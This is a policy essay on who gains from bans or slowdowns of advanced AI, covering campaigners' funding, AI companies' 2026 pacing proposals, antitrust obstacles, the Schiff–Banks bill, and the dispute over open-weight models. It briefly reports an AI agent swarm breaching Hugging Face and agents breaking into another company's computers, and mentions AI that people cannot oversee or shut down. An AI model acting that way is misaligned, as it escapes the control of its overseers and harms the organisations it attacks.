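Sanders presents AI as a conflict between ordinary people and a few billionaires. He toured the country in 2025 under the slogan "Fighting Oligarchy", before introducing either of his AI bills. The data centre moratorium, with its conditions on jobs, shared wealth and subsidies, fits that message closely. The superintelligence ban adds the fear of losing control. Members of Congress on the left also increasingly raise this fear. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn of the "catastrophic consequences of inaction".

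Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, also attacks Silicon Valley's billionaires, but as a nationalist. He clashed publicly with Elon Musk over visas for foreign engineers and has long campaigned against transhumanism, the aim of using technology to take people beyond their natural limits. Transformer found strong concern about advanced AI among the religious right. People who believe humans have a special place in creation may object to a machine built to surpass humans even if it is safe. They would gain little from a law that only spread the machine's profits more fairly.

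These groups can work together on a ban without agreeing on what to do with the AI that remains legal. Sanders wants a new federal department and strong unions, and few of Bannon's followers are likely to support either.

Politicians may also hope for votes. In a poll that FLI released with the statement, 30% of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted proof of safety and control first. Only 5% favoured unregulated development. FLI had a stake in the result, but the margin is large. Backing a bill that is unlikely to pass also carries little risk. However, Sanders does not face re-election until 2030, and the British peers who support Sobel's bill are not elected.

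### Donors and founders with AI companies

Tallinn is the campaign's closest link to the industry. He has been on FLI's board since it was founded and has donated to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.6 million from him for MIRI and $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reported in 2023 that he had invested early in DeepMind, now part of Google, and had led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the same round.

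A ban could help an investor in Anthropic if it froze the market and kept new rivals out. It could also destroy much of the shares' value, because investors are paying for what the company may build later. Tallinn has acknowledged that how much he gives away depends on his wealth. MIRI could therefore lose some of its funding if AI shares collapsed, which gives it a financial reason to treat Anthropic leniently.

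Tallinn's concern about AI came before his investments. Semafor traces it to a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in March 2009, before DeepMind or Anthropic existed. He said he invested to "displace money that doesn't care", and by 2023 he thought this plan had failed. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models, which would also restrict Anthropic. A cap might still burden other companies more, but his support for it is better evidence of sincerity than a promise that required no sacrifice.

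The fund has another apparent conflict of interest. Two of the advisers who recommended its 2025 grants, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. However, their panel recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million. A different panel recommended the rest.

Musk gives outsiders more reason for suspicion. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada in March 2023, signed the pause letter later that month, and announced the company in July. The letter called for a six-month pause only on models more powerful than GPT-4, so a newcomer could have used the time to catch up while OpenAI paused. Musk's concern was not new, since he had paid for FLI's first research grants years before, but his signature still adds little to the case for a pause. The letter's other signatories included many people with no AI company. FLI now refuses donations from any AI company and names Anthropic and Musk's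 SpaceXAI as examples.

### Salaries, influence and reputation

Some campaigners also make their living from this work. FLI's accounts for 2025 record $470,826 in payroll expenses for one board member. ControlAI would pay its principal staff about $350,000 if it reached its $50 million budget, though it says many of its employees could earn much more in the private sector today. An organisation that exists to prevent extinction would find it hard to announce that the danger had passed, because its donors would have less reason to give.

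Reputation can have the same effect. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) continues the argument. Either man would find it embarrassing to change his mind now. But MIRI worried about the danger long before books about it sold well, and its turn to campaigning did not quickly make it richer. Its spending stayed about level, and it missed its fundraising target by $2.6 million before Moskovitz's gift.

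ControlAI judges its staff by how many lawmakers speak publicly about extinction, and counts time spent promoting concern about job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. This keeps the message consistent, but it also rewards staff for winning agreement rather than for checking whether ControlAI is wrong. One critic has accused ControlAI's leaders of deceptive messaging about the risk, and Miotti replied that they had talked about extinction consistently for years.

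The groups are not fully independent. FLI funds PauseAI US, and Tallinn connects FLI with MIRI and the AI Futures Project. FLI also donates to Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses. The four groups' agreement should therefore count for less than if they had reached the same view separately. The signatures of Hinton, Mullen and Benanti, though collected by FLI, are better evidence that people without an obvious commercial stake share the concern.

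### Are the campaigners a front for AI companies?

The groups' funding and public positions suggest that they are not a front for the leading AI companies. FLI refuses donations from these companies, and its president wants their executives to face criminal charges if their systems cause significant harm. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) attacked OpenAI over reports that it had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous. On an FLI podcast, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti discussed the industry's lobbying and drew comparisons with tobacco regulation.

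Campaigners for a ban give Anthropic no special treatment, even though its investors have donated to MIRI. Miotti and colleagues criticise it for softening its public warnings, and Miotti has published a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI". A front group would be unlikely to ask every major government to outlaw its sponsors' most important project, even if it criticised them for show. Some doubt remains about ControlAI because it has undisclosed donors.

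The campaigners may still help the companies without meaning to. They quote Altman and Amodei to show that superintelligence is dangerous, and investors may conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are close to building something very powerful. A badly designed ban might also protect the largest developers from competition, just as the Baptists' Sunday laws helped bootleggers.

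## Would the leading AI companies gain from a ban or a slowdown?

During 2026 the leading AI companies asked governments to help them slow down together. They have not asked for a ban, which would cost them far more. A rule that slowed every developer equally could protect their lead, while a permanent ban on superintelligence would take away much of what their investors are paying for.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

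Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown or pause before the July breach at Hugging Face. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which the company wrote that it would be good to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anthropic expected to join such a pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it.

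Employees of several companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the U.S. government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. They did not specify when the tools should be used. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 verified signatories within two days. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

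On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed slowing down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

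His plan has three steps, and each binds different parties:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, would get the access an employee has and would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. For now this binds only Anthropic, by its own promise. Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This would bind Anthropic's main American competitors, and parts of it need government support to be legal.
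3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Chinese companies would be free to continue at full speed until Beijing agreed.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement the same day (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The companies took their appeal to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September.

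Six days later they got something much weaker from Washington. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

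None of these requests is a ban. Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is in some tension with Anthropic's earlier wish for the option of a temporary pause, although a company can want an option without wanting to use it yet. The November essay outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limits come closest to a prohibition, because they are meant to prevent one kind of development entirely.

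### Who would gain under four different rules

The table compares four rules that Congress might adopt, assuming that it could enforce them on every developer.

| Rule | Leading closed-model companies | Companies close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Lose the future revenue that supports their valuations | Lose the same prospect, with less already priced in |
| Freeze on all training | Keep their rank and save the cost of training | Cannot catch up |
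| Ceiling on capability | Lose their lead as others reach the ceiling | Catch up, then compete on price |
| Licensing with testing | Pay a cost they can easily bear | Pay a larger share of revenue, unless exempt |

The ban is the hardest of the four to explain as a scheme by the leading companies. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its latest fundraising, according to *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), an April newsletter from the law firm Cravath. At 20 times annual profit, that valuation would require earnings of about $43 billion a year, so the investors were paying largely for growth. How much growth a ban would remove depends on how it defines superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's definition, under which a system must outperform all humans, would leave companies room to keep improving their models. Under the precursor clause in S. 5493, they might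 have to withdraw products already on sale. Either way, they would save a lot of money on research, but probably not enough to make up for the lost growth.

A freeze would benefit whichever company was ahead when it began. No competitor could overtake it with a better model, and it could use its training computers to serve customers instead. A company that had just finished a large training run would do especially well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Anthropic is winning the race, so by this reasoning it should favor a freeze. But Amodei rejects one. He might do so to keep Anthropic growing, but not to protect its rank.

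A freeze that covered only American companies would be much worse for them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. At its recent pace, Kimi's developer would catch up about three months into the freeze and then move ahead. The true gap may be longer, because the estimate covers only publicly available models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, since the American models available to them would be less capable.

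A ceiling lets developers continue until their models reach a set level of capability. If that level matched today's best closed models, Kimi would reach it in about three months by Raschka's estimate, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, in about six. Customers could then buy similar capabilities from several sellers or download a model and run it themselves, so the leaders would have to cut their prices. A ceiling set well above today's models would hurt the leaders less at first, because they would reach it before anyone else and could charge more for their better models until the others caught up.

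Licensing usually burdens large companies less than small ones, but exemptions can reverse the advantage. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the federal government's planned review of new models appeared to leave out open-weight models. Some observers thought the omission would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles than the leaders.

Pacing, which the companies actually ask for, can preserve the leader's advantage, as a freeze would, or let competitors catch up, as a ceiling would, depending on whom it binds. Suppose the leader and a competitor both improve their models by one unit of capability a month, and the competitor is three units behind. The competitor needs three months to reach the leader's present level. A rule that halves everyone's speed leaves the gap at three units but doubles the leader's head start to six months. If the rule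 halves only the leader's speed, the competitor gains half a unit a month and catches up after six months.

Leading companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to want pacing that binds everyone. Amodei writes in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The November essay adds that the United States should maintain export controls, which limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, while it seeks coordination with China. Under these two policies, an agreement would slow Anthropic's American competitors, and a shortage of chips would slow its Chinese ones. That could also be the safest arrangement, if one shares his view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

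### The accusation of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. Critics made the same accusation about the employees' statement nine months later. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) listed it among the first criticisms, along with naivety about China and the objection that the companies could stop on their own.

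Karpf makes the same charge as Sacks, who wanted less regulation, but he wants the government to regulate more aggressively and not leave the design of the rules to the industry. He believes Amodei is sincere, but describes the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Under the plan, the government would force competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

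Anthropic's record gives some support to that prediction. In February 2026 it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public set of safety commitments that are not legally binding. Cravath (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer promise to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with Anthropic's argument that stopping alone achieves little. It also means Anthropic withdrew the promise when keeping it might have begun to hurt its business.

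Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that the law requires banks to accept supervisors and that banks risk heavy fines if they defy them, whereas an evaluator would have a desk at Anthropic only because Anthropic allowed it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator earning a fifth of that would soon be tempted to apply for one. If Anthropic or its backers paid for salaries that matched the staff's, the evaluators would hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company's collapse in 2001.

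A legal requirement, public funding and a ban on evaluators moving directly to jobs at the company would address much of this. Amodei supports a legal requirement. In his September essay he asks governments to require embedded evaluators, and in his November essay he proposes them for legislation. Karpf, who wrote before the November essay, is therefore too quick to conclude that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. He is right that the present arrangement is self-regulation, since Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted.

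By Carpenter and Moss's standard, all this shows at most an attempt at capture, because no law has yet moved in Anthropic's direction.

### Can one company slow down alone?

The companies answer that a single firm has no good way to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two companies may both prefer a world in which both slow down to one in which both race. But each can take the lead by racing if the other slows, and falls behind by slowing if the other races, so both race. Anthropic made the same point in the essay Felstead discusses, saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. No laboratory stopped in response to the 2023 pause letter, which is some evidence for this view.

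OpenAI has shown that a company can pause work alone for a short time, which weakens the claim that any unilateral pause is impossible. It paused parts of its frontier work in August after the Hugging Face breach. By its own account, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Neither pause was long enough to give competitors much of an advantage, so they are little evidence of what a year's delay would do. They do suggest that companies could do more alone than their leaders imply.

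Some of the companies' other positions predate the commercial interest. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, before Anthropic existed, and called for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023. He also writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for its mission. Outsiders cannot judge the size of those sacrifices without Anthropic's internal figures.

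However, Amodei did change his mind about slowing down itself. He now writes that a pause made little sense in 2023. Anthropic was far behind OpenAI then, and it is in front now that he asks for a slower pace. His explanation is plausible. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little, whereas today's agents have broken into another company's computers. People with different interests have also come to agree with him. Staff of Mistral and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend on open-weight models, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Altman and Hassabis are unlikely to want a rule whose main effect is to keep Anthropic ahead of them.

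Companies in second and third place can also gain from a truce. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to avoid falling behind the other three. If all four agree to halve their spending, each saves $5 billion and their ranking need not change, but customers wait longer for better models. Economists would call this a cartel, a group of competitors who agree to restrict what they produce. A cartel has the same incentive problem as a safety pause, since every member wants the others to hold back and is tempted to cheat. The argument that nobody can slow down alone therefore applies to both a sincere safety agreement and a profitable conspiracy, which is why the companies need either a law or permission from the antitrust authorities to slow down together.

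### Why a joint slowdown might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are the classic example. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

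Even if a court applied the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. A court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question. A losing defendant in a private antitrust case pays three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

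The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Companies face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to stop, because the law punishes agreements. A formal contract to stop is much riskier. In a middle version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output. The commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

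Companies can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission for an advance opinion, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) asked experts whether existing principles can separate genuine safety cooperation from collusion, so the question was still open two months after Amodei's essay.

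Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them. To do so, it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which is less than a general exemption. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The industry is therefore not united in asking for a waiver.

Felstead explains that a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy. Congress would set those thresholds, whereas under an antitrust waiver the companies would set them.

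### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill much broader than his waiver. An amendment that Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted in June contained an earlier version of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year.

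The sponsors presented the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) mainly as a defence against distillation by foreign laboratories, which train their own models on the outputs of American ones. Stopping this would directly benefit closed-model companies, because distillation lets competitors copy expensive work cheaply. But the bill reaches well beyond distillation, covering risks that include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, AI that people cannot oversee or shut down, and AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of these harms.

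The bill contains two exemptions. One lets companies share information and assistance about the listed risks, and the other lets them agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) mentions only delays to deployment, but the bill's wording would also cover a joint halt to training. The bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last.

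Before a joint delay begins, the companies must send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. If someone sues them, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action had another purpose. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop them if they cannot prove this, or if the delay would probably increase the overall risk.

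These are real limits, and the burden of proof especially should worry a company whose emails discuss market share. But the bill still leaves the companies a lot of control. They have to notify the Justice Department but do not need its approval. The department must keep the notices from the public, so customers, smaller competitors and other affected people might never learn why a model was late. The bill also states that it does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but this sentence applies only to the exemption for sharing information. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office lists all three as remaining illegal without mentioning this restriction. A price-fixing scheme would probably fail the purpose test anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the sentence to joint delays.

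The sponsors' list of endorsers includes only one frontier developer, Google, alongside the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited. This is a clear case of the bootlegger-and-Baptist pattern. The institute's support might also mean that the bill is useful, since an organisation that wants AI development stopped has a reason to let companies stop it. Smaller firms are less well placed to use the exemption. Just Security notes that the Frontier Model Forum, through which the biggest developers already share safety information, has no start-up members, and SpaceXAI does not belong either.

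The bill, S. 5105, went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026). Like the Sanders bills, it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely through Amodei's 12 September essay and the public replies that day, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable.

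Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for rules. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. His clients' legal claim is that they are getting too little progress for their money. That fits oddly with his warning, but antitrust law requires a plaintiff to show an injury to competition.

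The plaintiffs will have difficulty proving both an agreement and harm. Executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain a claim. The one firm commitment in Amodei's essay, to admit evaluators, was Anthropic's own. As for harm, subscribers can hardly have received worse models in the six days between the essay and the suit. The case would be much stronger if the companies later delayed products together, or if internal messages showed that they had agreed on terms before 12 September.

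The suit may influence the companies even if it fails. Federal enforcers seem unlikely to act, since a White House official quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) saw no problem with concentration in AI. But a private lawsuit does not need the government's support, and this one shows that even talking about a slowdown can bring the companies to court. That helps explain why they have asked for legal protection, though it does not settle how much they should get.

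*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) argues that the AI companies should get no antitrust exemption and calls their request for one "a ruse". It accepts that the companies may need to talk, and proposes another way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". This position is reasonable for discussions about test methods or security threats, which carry less legal risk. It is harder to defend for a binding agreement to slow down, because the per se rule is a serious obstacle that only Congress can remove with certainty.

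### Anthropic's sale of shares

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, six weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Karpf had already cited the preparations as a reason for doubt, writing that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The company was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion, close to the annual output of the United States economy, and had reported two profitable quarters in a row.

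A company that is selling shares has reasons to exaggerate the danger of its products. Investors may take its warnings, and those of campaigners, as a sign of how valuable the technology is. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development could also reassure investors that competitors will not overtake the company next year and that it can spend less on keeping ahead of them.

The same sale gives the company reasons to play the danger down. Buyers worry about lawsuits, expensive rules and slower growth. A $30 trillion market presumably depends on AI that can do a large part of all human work, and a ban on superintelligence might prohibit such AI. An executive who thought a long halt was necessary would find it very hard to say so while selling the shares. Amodei's position, that the industry should slow down but not stop, best suits a company in his situation. He would also propose it if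 he sincerely believed that AI is dangerous and that its benefits are worth pursuing, so the position alone cannot reveal his motive.

Delaying the share sale would not by itself make AI safer, contrary to what Karpf's remark seems to imply, though Anthropic could spend the money it raises on more computing. OpenAI has the same conflict of interest, since it was reportedly planning its own share sale in 2026. Either company would give better evidence of sincerity by delaying a profitable model for a long time while competitors kept selling theirs.

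## Who opposes bans and limits on open-weight models, and what would they lose?

Most companies that make money from AI sell chips, cloud computing or software built on models that someone else trained, rather than a leading closed model of their own. They usually do better when good models are cheap and easy to get. In the summer of 2026, about 270 companies and organisations signed a letter against restricting open-weight models. The letter does not mention superintelligence or the bills to ban it, but most of the signatories would also lose something from a halt to frontier training, because it would cut off the supply of better models, both open-weight and closed.

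### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models the company tested. K3 cost far less to use than the leading American models.

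Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The options officials had considered in 2025 included having the Commerce Department add Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence. Security agencies could also have published a warning, or the White House could have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left the government.

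Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, complained about foreign exploitation of American models in an April memo (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations (Axios, 2026, *White House draws new AI line on China*). A White House official said Moonshot had also used banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot's head of enterprise business denied the copying and credited the model's original design.

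Twenty-five companies and organisations published their reply, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. They did not mention China or Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign, and *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) called them the companies with most to gain from a crackdown.

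The list doubled to 50 within two days and included OpenAI and Google. By 2 August it had 235 names (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Only a few hyphens in the text changed, so the late signers won no concessions.

Anthropic still refused to sign. Dario Amodei answered the critics in a statement from Anthropic on 27 July, the same day Moonshot released K3's weights (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and proposed controls on chips, distillation and unsafe models instead.

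The administration then backed away from its toughest options. Officials had discussed forbidding American cloud companies to do business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times sources cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. After the industry's outcry, officials turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

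This comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture than anything Anthropic has achieved. The technology companies campaigned together to get officials to drop restrictions, and they succeeded. But the evidence comes largely from unnamed officials, and the Chinese president's planned visit in September gave the White House another reason to wait. Nobody has shown that the abandoned measures would have served the public, and Amodei himself thinks a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would do nothing about his main fears.

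### What cheap models do for the signatories

Models and computing power are complements, meaning that people use them together, like printers and ink, and demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on a closed model, of which $40,000 pays for computing and $60,000 goes to the developer for the model. If an equally good model were free, the company could spend the whole budget on computing. A chip maker's gain would be less than $60,000, though, because closed developers spend much of their income on chips.

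| Business | Examples | What open-weight models do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Bring in customers who run models themselves |
| Cloud and enterprise software | Microsoft, IBM | Supply models to sell alongside computing and software, without reliance on one developer |
| Model hosting | Hugging Face | Attract developers to its site |
| Open-weight development | Meta, Mistral | Win users and put pressure on closed rivals' prices |
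| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz | Let start-ups launch products without training a model |

Nvidia's biggest customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips. If they succeed, users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and the developers who use them, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai. Those models would help make Nvidia's hardware the industry standard.

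Nvidia also has more to lose than most signatories from a broader ban. Sanders's data centre moratorium would stop construction of the buildings that house Nvidia's chips, and a pause on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons to buy them. Anthropic's proposal to stop selling powerful chips to China would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Neither company is neutral in their disagreements about national security.

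Microsoft has a financial interest in both closed and open models. 吕 calls it OpenAI's largest shareholder and interprets its signature as a hedge, since open models running on Microsoft's cloud protect it from depending on a single closed supplier. IBM's customers have similar worries about dependence. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it can afford to give models away, which limits what closed developers can charge. Mistral has no such income and must make money from services around its models. Limits on open weights would make AI companies more expensive to start and make it harder for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, to sell its stakes at a profit.

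Many other signatories only use the models. Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, favors open models partly because they are cheap. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" on the industry. Senator Cotton's office has cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. The true share may be much lower if the estimate covers only start-ups that already use open weights. Even so, many companies have something to lose, and few of them could train a replacement.

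A few signatories, including Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, have weaker commercial motives. Both promoted open software long before commercial chatbots existed, so their support is better evidence than Nvidia's that the case for openness has merit, although the Linux Foundation depends on fees from corporate members.

### Why OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later

OpenAI could sign the letter without changing much. It had published open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its most valuable technology private (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). Signatories don't have to release anything, and the letter accepts that developers have "legitimate concerns" about unlawful copying of closed models. OpenAI could therefore support open weights in principle and still ask for action against Chinese distillation. Tech Brew's *An open and not-so-shut debate* says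 both OpenAI and Anthropic privately lobbied for tighter restrictions.

OpenAI also had reason to fear government control over which models a company may offer. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it had worked "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Forlini suggests this experience may explain OpenAI's opposition to a ban on Chinese models. Embarrassment may also have contributed, since news coverage of the letter focused on who was missing from it.

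Google did not sign at first, but its later decision to sign fits its business better. It sells closed models, but it also rents out computing power, designs chips and publishes a family of smaller open-weight models. According to the New York Times, Google executives were among those who worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to lock in the two companies' market position.

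Reports conflict about whether Amazon signed the open letter because it joined late. On 26 July, iFeng's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026) counted 50 signatories and said Amazon was not among them, which it linked to Amazon's large investment in Anthropic. That was probably accurate on the day, but Willison names Amazon among the signatories on 2 August. Amazon also appears in the longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), together with Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, while Anthropic is absent. Amazon would profit as an investor if regulators protected Anthropic, but it also sells the computing power that customers use to run open models, and it has since released its own open-weight model, Ergo.

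### What happens once the weights are public

Both sides accept that publication is irreversible. The signatories themselves wrote that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides disagree about how much this adds to the danger and whether the benefits outweigh it.

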